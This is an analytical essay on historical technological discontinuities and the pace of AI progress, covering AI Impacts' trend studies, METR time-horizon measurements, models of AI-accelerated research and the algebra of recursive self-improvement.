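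Several of these jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 mph, close to the record average speed of an ocean liner at the time, but it had far too little range to cross an ocean. Aircraft then got faster for years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. The first aeroplane to cross nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner.

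Physics made a jump almost unavoidable for missiles. A missile coasts for most of its flight, and to coast across the Atlantic it has to travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aircraft of 1957. Grace points out that anyone who compared progress in rockets and aircraft could have predicted the jump.

Other jumps depended more on what somebody was willing to pay for. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds, and shipbuilders took about forty years to build a larger one. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it was inaccurate and fired a small payload, and its main purpose was apparently to frighten people.

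High-temperature superconductors came from a scientific surprise. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins. In 1986 a ceramic superconducted at roughly that temperature, and the following year a related one did so above 90 kelvins. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year before the discovery, and it rose by 5.7 kelvins a year afterwards.

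Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one such change of pace, and in 14 of these a change of pace coincided with a jump. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method probably creates part of the pattern, because AI Impacts usually waited until the third point before starting a new, steeper trend. It therefore compared the first points after any acceleration with the old, slower rate, which makes them look like jumps.

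### Explosives and telecommunications

Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. Over roughly a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had doubled twice, from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another eleven doublings. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump about 7,000 years ahead of the exponential trend and more than 3,000 years ahead of the alternative trends it used.

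There was no such jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, each additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. Spreading the Manhattan Project's full cost over the nine bombs built by then raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000 a ton. An American plan from 2013 works out at very roughly $400 a ton, so nuclear explosives did eventually become cheap, but it took decades.

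This comparison understates the bomb's cost-effectiveness, because the TNT price leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional weapon. The comparison also leaves out delivery. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, notes that one aircraft could do the work that had previously taken many, so the cost of using the weapons may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of making them.

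The figure of 7,000 years is also large in large part because chemical explosives had improved so slowly. Weight for weight, the bomb was about 2,250 times as powerful as its best predecessor. If explosives had been tripling in power every year, the same advance would have put them at most seven years ahead, too few for AI Impacts to count. Some measures of AI have grown at least that fast, so if advances are measured in years, one in AI that most people would call enormous could be missed.

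Engineers rate a telecommunications link by multiplying the amount of data it carries per second by the distance it can carry that data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of more than ten years ahead of trend in this measure between 1840 and 2015, from the telegraph to modern optical fibre.

That finding depends on which curve is fitted to earlier growth. If that growth was exponential, optical fibre arrived 27 years early. AI Impacts prefers a curve whose growth rate rises exponentially, which fits the record better and leaves no jump. The data also omit minor improvements to each technology. Once better copper cables and poorer early fibres are included, AI Impacts thinks the real gap was probably no more than a factor of two, or about six years of progress. In 2023 it acknowledged errors in this analysis that it had not yet corrected,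 but it expected the conclusion to hold.

Sparse records can hide jumps as well as create the appearance of them. AI Impacts has figures for European book production only at intervals of fifty or a hundred years, so it can't tell how abruptly the printing press raised output, only that the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

### Do jumps depend on what people measure?

The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for short messages, but it was no advance for messages longer than about 1,400 words, which still arrived sooner by ship.

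AI Impacts sorted its measures by how close they come to a technology's purpose. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is desirable but isn't the main point. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, comes closer to the purpose.

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of over 10 years | With a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
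| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other kinds | 8 | 1 | 1 |

One explanation Grace finds plausible is that people search hard for ways to improve the things they care about most, and there are usually many small improvements to find. Features are also easier to change suddenly, because a designer can get more of one by giving up something else, as the builders of the Paris Gun did.

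Grace also considers an explanation based on falling costs. If every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, somebody will start each one as soon as it is barely worthwhile, so none will suddenly become a bargain. This explanation does not fit the atomic bomb. A few years before it existed, even physicists generally thought it was impossible, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall.

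The evidence that performance is smoother than features is weak. If both were equally prone to jumps, a gap as wide as 13 out of 16 features against 2 out of 6 performance trends would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The trends also overlap, since four of the product features are different ways of recording the world's tallest structures. The classification is debatable too. All three of AI Impacts' measures of transatlantic speed had large jumps, so it cannot have counted any of them as product performance, although speed is much of what a passenger or a telegraph customer pays for. Adding them would change the performance count from 2 out of 6 to 5 out of 9.

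Transatlantic travel also shows that effort does not always smooth progress. Shipping companies had competed for about eighty years to have the fastest liner, so the record rose in small steps. But they improved only ships, and the speed of crossing still jumped when aircraft became able to make the trip. Competition may therefore smooth progress within a technological paradigm without smoothing the change to the next one. Grace lists the effect of effort among the questions the investigation left open.

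### A less selective sample

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so it regards its figures as a loose upper bound on how often they occur in similar trends. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer estimate by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably had not chosen them for their jumps. He read about each one and concluded that 19 had a discontinuity (a big one in 12 cases), 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not.

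Sempere then assumed that about a third of the big discontinuities would pass AI Impacts' tests for size and robustness. That leaves four technologies out of 50, or 8 percent, compared with 32 percent of AI Impacts' trends. The assumption has a little support, because AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had probably had a big discontinuity, and had found large, robust jumps in three.

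Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but the judgements are looser because they rest mostly on encyclopaedia articles instead of data. Sempere concedes that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. The list also mixes broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms, and a broad field has more places where a jump could occur.

### Long waits and sudden steps

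Progress can also be jerky without running ahead of its long-run trend. In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the common belief that a technology's performance follows a single S-curve, using 14 technologies from the markets for computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. They found long periods without improvement followed by sharp rises, rather than one S-curve. In later work that included lighting, they describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc lamps, then regained the lead with a big improvement after almost twenty years.

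In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built a forecasting model on this pattern. It predicts when a technology will next improve and by how much. They tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, using one measure for each market, such as light per watt for lamps and energy per kilogram for car batteries. In forecasts of the last five years of data, the model's median error was 0.20, compared with 0.27 for a logistic S-curve and 0.45 for an exponential.

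A forecast of no change scored 0.24, also better than either curve. Many products barely improved in five years, so this test favours any model with flat stretches. Over twenty years, a forecast of no change would surely do much worse.

Some of the flatness also comes from how Sood and colleagues collected their data. They recorded only the best product on sale and assumed that nothing improved between the steps they found. Many of the steps were also small. In their model, the average step for magnetic storage is a gain of about 42 percent every 15 months, which would look like a smooth exponential on a chart covering several decades.

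AI Impacts' formula would miss many steps of this kind, because it subtracts the years that passed before the step. Suppose a measure gains two units a year on average, but stays flat for 20 years and then rises by 40 units. The rise equals 20 years of average progress, and 20 years have passed, so the formula gives a jump of zero. People at the time would still see 20 years of progress arrive at once. Plateaus followed by sudden steps could therefore be common even if jumps ahead of the trend are rare.

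### Two base rates from the same data

Both sides of the argument about AI takeoff can find support in AI Impacts' figures, partly because they give two very different base rates. The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, or a 1 percent chance per decade. But these jumps, which made up only 1.4 percent of the data points, supplied 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend.

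The 1 percent figure is an estimate of the chance of a jump in a given decade. It is probably too low for modern technology, because it averages over many centuries and most of the jumps came after 1800. The 14 percent figure is closer to the chance that a technology will pass a particular level, such as human ability at some task, during a jump. Both figures come from trends that the researchers selected for their jumps, so both are likely to be too high for technology in general.

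People who expect gradual progress, such as Paul Christiano, can point out that even in this sample 86 percent of progress came in other ways, and that none of the six performance measures had a large jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) called the base rate extremely low and found no compelling reason to treat AI as an exception, although it considered the question open. By 2020, Grace had concluded that large jumps were more common than the project first suggested, but still not very common. Sempere went further. In a comment on a published *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, he objected that the true base rate for big discontinuities was much higher than the 5 percent repeatedly cited there.

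Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a sudden change near human-level AI, argues that progress may look gradual on measures chosen in hindsight, but not on the ones people cared about at the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his argument and gives the example of an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the AI transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

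The telecommunications record fits this objection quite well, since optical fibre looks like a jump or a continuation depending on which curve it is compared with. AI Impacts' breakdown counts against the objection, because the measures closest to what people wanted were smoother, but there were only six such measures. Anyone who applies these base rates to AI also has to decide which kind of measure to use. A test score is arguably a feature, since few people want high scores for their own sake, while the amount of useful research an AI completes is closer to its purpose.

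## Has AI progress been smooth so far?

The record of AI progress fits a fairly straight line, but some inventions contributed far more to that progress than others. In language models, two changes seem to account for most of the improvement in training methods over a decade.

### Two inventions and a growing budget

Language models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power, and partly because better methods achieve more with the same computing power. A 2024 estimate put the gain from better methods at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

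They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the computing needed to reach a given result. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, swapped out one modern part at a time, and recorded how much computing each version needed to predict unseen text equally well. Most parts reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for all the differences between a modern Transformer and an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, gives a factor of 21.7, but together the changes made small models only 7.9 times as efficient.

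This is far from 22,000. To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. The advantage was 7.9-fold for an easy prediction target and 29-fold for a harder one.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose each design's prediction error, above some floor that neither can get below, falls as a power of computing, with exponent α for the old design and a larger exponent β for the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives

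f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

so the gain keeps rising as long as developers keep spending more. For example, suppose an invention's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing. Training budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so its measured gain would rise by about 53 percent a year. A researcher comparing each year's models with the old design would see smooth progress in methods, although nobody had invented anything since the first year. Compared with the new design, progress would be zero.

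Extrapolating their results to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer supplies 352-fold. Another 3.7-fold comes from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads. Together these make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, since

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

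and everything else they counted adds only a factor of about 2.6.

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion, so the results must be extrapolated a long way. The second of the two big changes also shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional computing into larger models rather than more text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla project found that model size and the amount of text should grow together. Others later traced OpenAI's mistake partly to the small size of the models it had studied.

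The total is therefore much less certain than the finding that two changes account for most of it. If the Transformer's advantage had stayed at 60-fold, an earlier estimate for the switch, the total would fall to about 570-fold, but the two changes would still account for around 85 percent of it. The comparison also leaves out later improvements to the LSTM, so part of the gap may reflect research that the older design never received, as Arthur argued about the steam car.

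This is close to what an evolutionary model with unequal innovations would predict. A new paradigm arrived, many small refinements followed, and rapidly growing effort made the result look regular. If training budgets stopped growing, the gain from the Transformer would also stop growing, unless researchers found a successor.

### Measuring AI in human working time

Prediction error is hard to relate to anything useful. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, proposed the time horizon as a more meaningful measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits the curve

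p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t, β sets how quickly p falls as t increases, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the time the AI spends working, which is usually much shorter.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025). On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so its chance of success on a given two-hour task was often far from 50 percent.

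From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. In August 2025, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had shortened to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought a much larger jump was possible that year because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but none came.

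METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold a year. The table compares some of the measurements with a doubling every seven months, starting from OpenAI's o3.

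| AI | Date | 50% time horizon | Seven-month doubling from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 1 h 32 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | 2 h |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 h | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | about 4 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | about a working week | about 10 h |

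No single release took AI far ahead of its trend by the standard AI Impacts uses. Even the rise from 5 to 12 hours in two and a half months put Opus 4.6 only about six months ahead. But the trend itself became steeper, and a forecast that extended the original trend from o3 would have been too low by a factor of about four within nineteen months. METR has found evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which may explain some of the recent acceleration.

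Another test shows a small jump when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and the first was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a separate set of machine-learning tasks and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months. On that test, o1-preview reached a time horizon of 6.2 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for a leading model released less than three months earlier. This is about five months ahead of the test's trend. Progress then slowed, and by April 2025 o4-mini had reached only 8.4 hours. The margins of error are wide, but a jump followed by slower growth is what we would expect from Anderson and Tushman's cycle.

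### How solid is the line?

Time horizons depend on estimates of how long tasks take people, and those estimates are weakest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. In March, correcting a statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, according to METR's (2026) note on its modelling assumptions. By May, METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but most of its human times are still estimates.

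Errors of this kind do much less damage to the growth rate than to the horizons themselves. If every human time is too low by the same factor c, then every horizon is too low by c, and

ln(c × h) = ln c + ln h

so the whole line moves up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger called ErnestScribbler, confirms this with METR's data. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

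An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and AI has improved faster than the chart shows. If this error grew to a factor of two over six years, the true horizon would have doubled about 11.3 times instead of 10.3, and a seven-month doubling time would fall to about 6.4 months.

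The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that a tenfold increase in human time always adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI passed through the easy range some time ago, which makes the recent acceleration more impressive.

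A larger reservation is that METR's original tasks have answers a computer can check, and companies can train AI on such problems very effectively. The November update added tasks that require judgement, including designing new tests of AI for METR to use. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier. But there are too few judgement tasks to fit a trend.

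### A forecast overtaken in weeks

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show that the trend is hard to use even with expert knowledge. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a prediction from 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

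Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate was imprecise because the test had few tasks left that the AI could not do. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it could do 14 at least some of the time. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

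Assuming a 40-hour working week, METR's November result falls at the top of the January range and well below the March guess. The January forecast was too low, as Cotra said, but the correction may have been too large. The test also changed in between, and December's releases could still raise the figure. A forecast that gave more weight to the faster 2024–2025 trend would have come closer than either.

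Cotra also doubts that time horizons will mean much beyond a few weeks. Fixing one software bug is hard to divide among several people, while a year-long project is usually a collection of smaller tasks. If AIs could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, they might be able to handle projects of almost any length. The measured horizon would then rise sharply after only a modest improvement in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months and require an understanding of the whole.

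### Progress as a product of S-curves

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani propose a reason the trend might soon end. They treat a model's ability as the product of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve. For current AI, the two technologies are the base model, which learns from large amounts of text, and reasoning.

Multiplying S-curves gives a different result from adding them. Ge, Bastani and Bastani prove a theorem about the product

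f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where x is time, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the standard S-curve, k is the number of technologies, and their inflection points are α apart, with α at least 2. Before any technology reaches its inflection point, each contributes a factor that grows like e^x, so the product grows like e^(kx). As each one levels off, it stops contributing. With three technologies, the growth rate falls from about 3 to 2, then 1, then 0. Progress continues for a while, but at a declining percentage rate, and the total finally levels off.

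The theorem assumes a fixed list of technologies. If researchers kept adding new ones, growth could continue indefinitely, as it can when S-curves add up. Ge and colleagues accept this but argue that nobody can guarantee the necessary breakthroughs. Their argument is sound and applies to any extrapolation, but we can't use it to predict when the trend will end.

To date the inflection points, they fitted curves to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A single S-curve put the inflection point in June 2025. The version with two technologies put the inflection point for the base model at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026.

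Later measurements contradict the single S-curve. The leading time horizons on either side of the inflection point in June 2025 were 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. The curve levels off at twice its value at that point, which gives a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. METR published an estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, two months before the paper appeared, although the margin of error was wide. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the 95 percent interval is above the ceiling.

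The version with two technologies is harder to reject because reasoning could still double after its inflection point and few months have passed since June 2026. However, a forecaster would not expect a doubling time of 3.6 months in November if both technologies were past their fastest growth.

Ge and colleagues' scoring method also favoured a plateau. They measured fit by the average squared error in minutes, and the single S-curve scored 27 while METR's exponential scored 340. But this measure depends almost entirely on the last few models, so a curve can fit the early models badly and still score well. A 20 percent error adds 0.16 to the sum when the horizon is 2 minutes and 1,024 when it is 160 minutes.

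The score also penalises overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. If the true horizon is 160 minutes, predicting 320 gives a squared error of 25,600, while predicting 80 gives only 6,400. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors are equal in size. METR chose its exponential to minimise logarithmic errors, so it was not designed to do well on this score. The paper acknowledges that the two fits are not directly comparable.

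METR rejects S-curve fits because data with no slowdown barely constrain where the curve would level off. But a good exponential fit doesn't show that growth will stay exponential either. According to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable models fit METR's results equally well but give very different predictions.

### Days on a test, minutes at work

The trend might hold for METR's tasks but not for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons derived from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how well AI does tasks inside the two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-derived horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

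Naam's ratios imply that the companies' own horizons are only minutes long. Naam calculates that an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best AI on 1 September 2026 is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which makes those figures about 12 and 9 minutes. Faisal gives 16 minutes for OpenAI after an adjustment, but that difference is small compared with a ratio of 33. OpenAI itself reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones, so Naam's arithmetic is not the only evidence for the gap.

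Part of the difference comes from how the time horizons were measured. Naam converted scores from an index of many AI tests into time horizons rather than using METR's measurements directly. METR's human testers also come to each task without background knowledge, like a newly hired contractor, whereas an employee knows the company's software. Work that takes the contractor two hours might take the employee thirty minutes, which alone would make the AI's horizon look four times shorter at the company.

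Impossible or badly described tasks could account for more, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and its success falls off with task length as GPT-5's did. Its 80 percent horizon is then about 7 hours. If 15 percent of tasks of every length are impossible, the AI has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, so its 80 percent horizon drops to about 80 minutes even though it is as capable as before.

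These explanations would mostly shift the line without changing its slope, so Naam's other claim is more serious. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies. If that continues, fast progress on tests will be weak evidence of progress at work. But four months at one company is a short record, and employees may give AI messier problems as it improves, which would hide some of the gain.

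AI models also do poorly on tests of real office work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six leading models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. METR had found that AI did much worse when people judged the whole result than on automatic checks, which a program may pass even if it is too untidy to use.

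### From never to every time

The result of a pass-or-fail test can jump even when the underlying ability rises gradually. If a task has n steps and an AI completes each with probability p, it completes them all with probability

pⁿ

Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 50 steps, and successive AIs halve the chance of failing at each step.

| Chance of failing at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
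|---|---|
| 8% | 2% |
| 4% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 78% |

Someone who counts only completed attacks will see almost nothing at first, then a rapid rise. The first halving adds 11 percentage points and the next two add 23 and 25, although the improvement in each step is the same. A government that looked only at failed attempts might conclude that the danger was remote.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both of these OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. No AI had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

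The change from never to every time exaggerates the improvement, but the improvement must still have been large. In five runs, an AI that succeeds 20 percent of the time has about a one in three chance of failing every run, and one that succeeds 80 percent of the time has the same chance of succeeding in every run. A rise from 20 to 80 percent could therefore look like a rise from 0 to 100. Even a rise from 20 to 80 percent requires the failure rate at each step to fall about sevenfold, regardless of the number of steps. If failure rates halved every 3.6 months, in line with METR's latest trend, this would take about ten months.

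The calculation assumes that one mistake ends the attack, but a real attacker can often try again or find another route. The test was also easier than a real break-in, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the AIs extra access. The threshold still matters, because an AI that can get through only 45 steps of an attack does much less harm than one that can finish it. The institute could get earlier warning by recording how far each AI gets.

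### Chess and AlexNet

Computer chess has a longer record than language models and a less arbitrary scale. The Elo rating system predicts results from the difference d between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

AI Impacts examined the ratings of the top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of progress, and the association had moved its testing to faster computers around that time.

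The public saw a more abrupt change. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to an improved version the next year. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year needs 16 years to go from 400 points below the champion to 400 above, and its expected score rises from 9 to 91 percent over that time. But the winner of a match can change from one year to the next.

AI Impacts also found no jump of more than ten years for AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. This result is more surprising, since many researchers date the modern era of AI from AlexNet. The winning error rate had been 28 percent in 2010 and 26 percent in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16 percent. A rough calculation from the contest results puts AlexNet three years ahead of a straight-line trend, or four years ahead of an exponential one. Neither figure is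 precise, because there were only two earlier contests to compare it with.

The absence of ten-year jumps in AI rules out very little. If the longest time horizon doubles every seven months, a single AI would have to extend it about 145,000-fold to be ten years ahead of the trend.

AlexNet mattered mainly because most competitors soon switched to similar networks. The winning error rate had fallen by about 9 percent between the first two contests. In the three years after AlexNet, it fell by about 40 percent a year and was below 4 percent by 2015. As with jet aircraft, this faster progress added more than the initial jump.

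## How fast would progress be if AI did the research?

Human research produced the past trends in chips, aircraft and energy, and research effort usually grew slowly. On chips, for example, it grew by about 7 percent a year. AI could increase research effort very quickly, because a company can add AI researchers by buying more computers or by finding a way to run more AIs on the ones it has. Past trends could then be a poor guide to the pace of progress.

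Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this speeds up the work. Full recursive self-improvement would mean that an AI could design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

### A worked example of feedback

The figures here are invented. Let N be the total number of trials that researchers have ever made, and let capability be

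A = N^a

where a measures how much capability responds to more trials. If a is 0.5, capability doubles each time the total number of trials quadruples. In Muth's random search a is 1, taking capability as the inverse of cost, and links between parts make it smaller.

Suppose the total number of trials doubles every year, so capability grows by 41 percent a year. Then AI makes researchers ten times as productive, and from that day they run ten times as many trials as they otherwise would have. Capability grows by 232 percent in the first year, 68 percent in the second and 51 percent in the third, and the rate soon returns to about 41 percent. Capability ends up higher than it would have been by a factor of 10^a, or about 3.2, which puts it permanently 3.3 years ahead of its old schedule.

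That is the result if AI helps once. If each improvement in AI also speeds up the research, the rate of trials depends on capability. With a fixed amount of computing power,

trials per year ∝ A^b = N^(ab)

and everything turns on the product ab. Below 1, each doubling of capability takes longer than the last. At exactly 1, the doublings take equal time and growth is exponential. Above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before and growth runs away, reaching infinity on a finite date. The table keeps a at 0.5 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

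| Product ab | Time for three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.9 | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 2.6 years | 5.8 years |
| 1.5 | 1.75 years | 2 years |

A real runaway would end at some limit that the formula leaves out. Crossing the threshold also changes the pace only gradually. After three doublings, a loop slightly too weak to run away is less than a year behind one slightly stronger than necessary.

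### Returns to software research

Economists have a published version of this condition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the version for AI, A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, while β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AIs do all the research, then L = C × A, where C is computing power, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. Substituting this gives

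dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, growth keeps accelerating if λ exceeds β. This is the condition ab > 1, with λ in place of b and 1/β in place of a. The ratio λ/β is the return to software research, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

On Bloom and colleagues' figures, the same ratio for chip density was between four and five, far above the threshold. Progress in chip density still didn't run away, because denser chips did not increase the number of chip researchers in the same proportion. If AI did the research, better AI would increase the research workforce in that proportion, so a modest past trend doesn't rule out runaway progress.

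The condition also holds up fairly well under different measures of capability. If one analyst's index is the square of another's, a doubles and b halves, so the product stays the same. But the equation models gains in efficiency, not intelligence, so it describes a growing number of equally able AI researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

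A different simplification, treating feedback as continuous, makes the equation too explosive. Developers have to finish a new AI before it can help with the next one. The paper proves that growth cannot reach infinity on a finite date unless the length of this cycle, called the generation time, shrinks towards zero fast enough. The paper describes that as highly unlikely, since training always takes some time.

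A minimum generation time limits a takeoff, but progress could still be extremely fast. Suppose each cycle takes three months, and successive cycles multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Capability would rise more than 32,000-fold in a year, although it would never become infinite.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence on how strong the feedback is today is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

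The underlying measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

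The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That pattern would look like the burst in the worked example, but the internal models make a lasting change of slope more likely.

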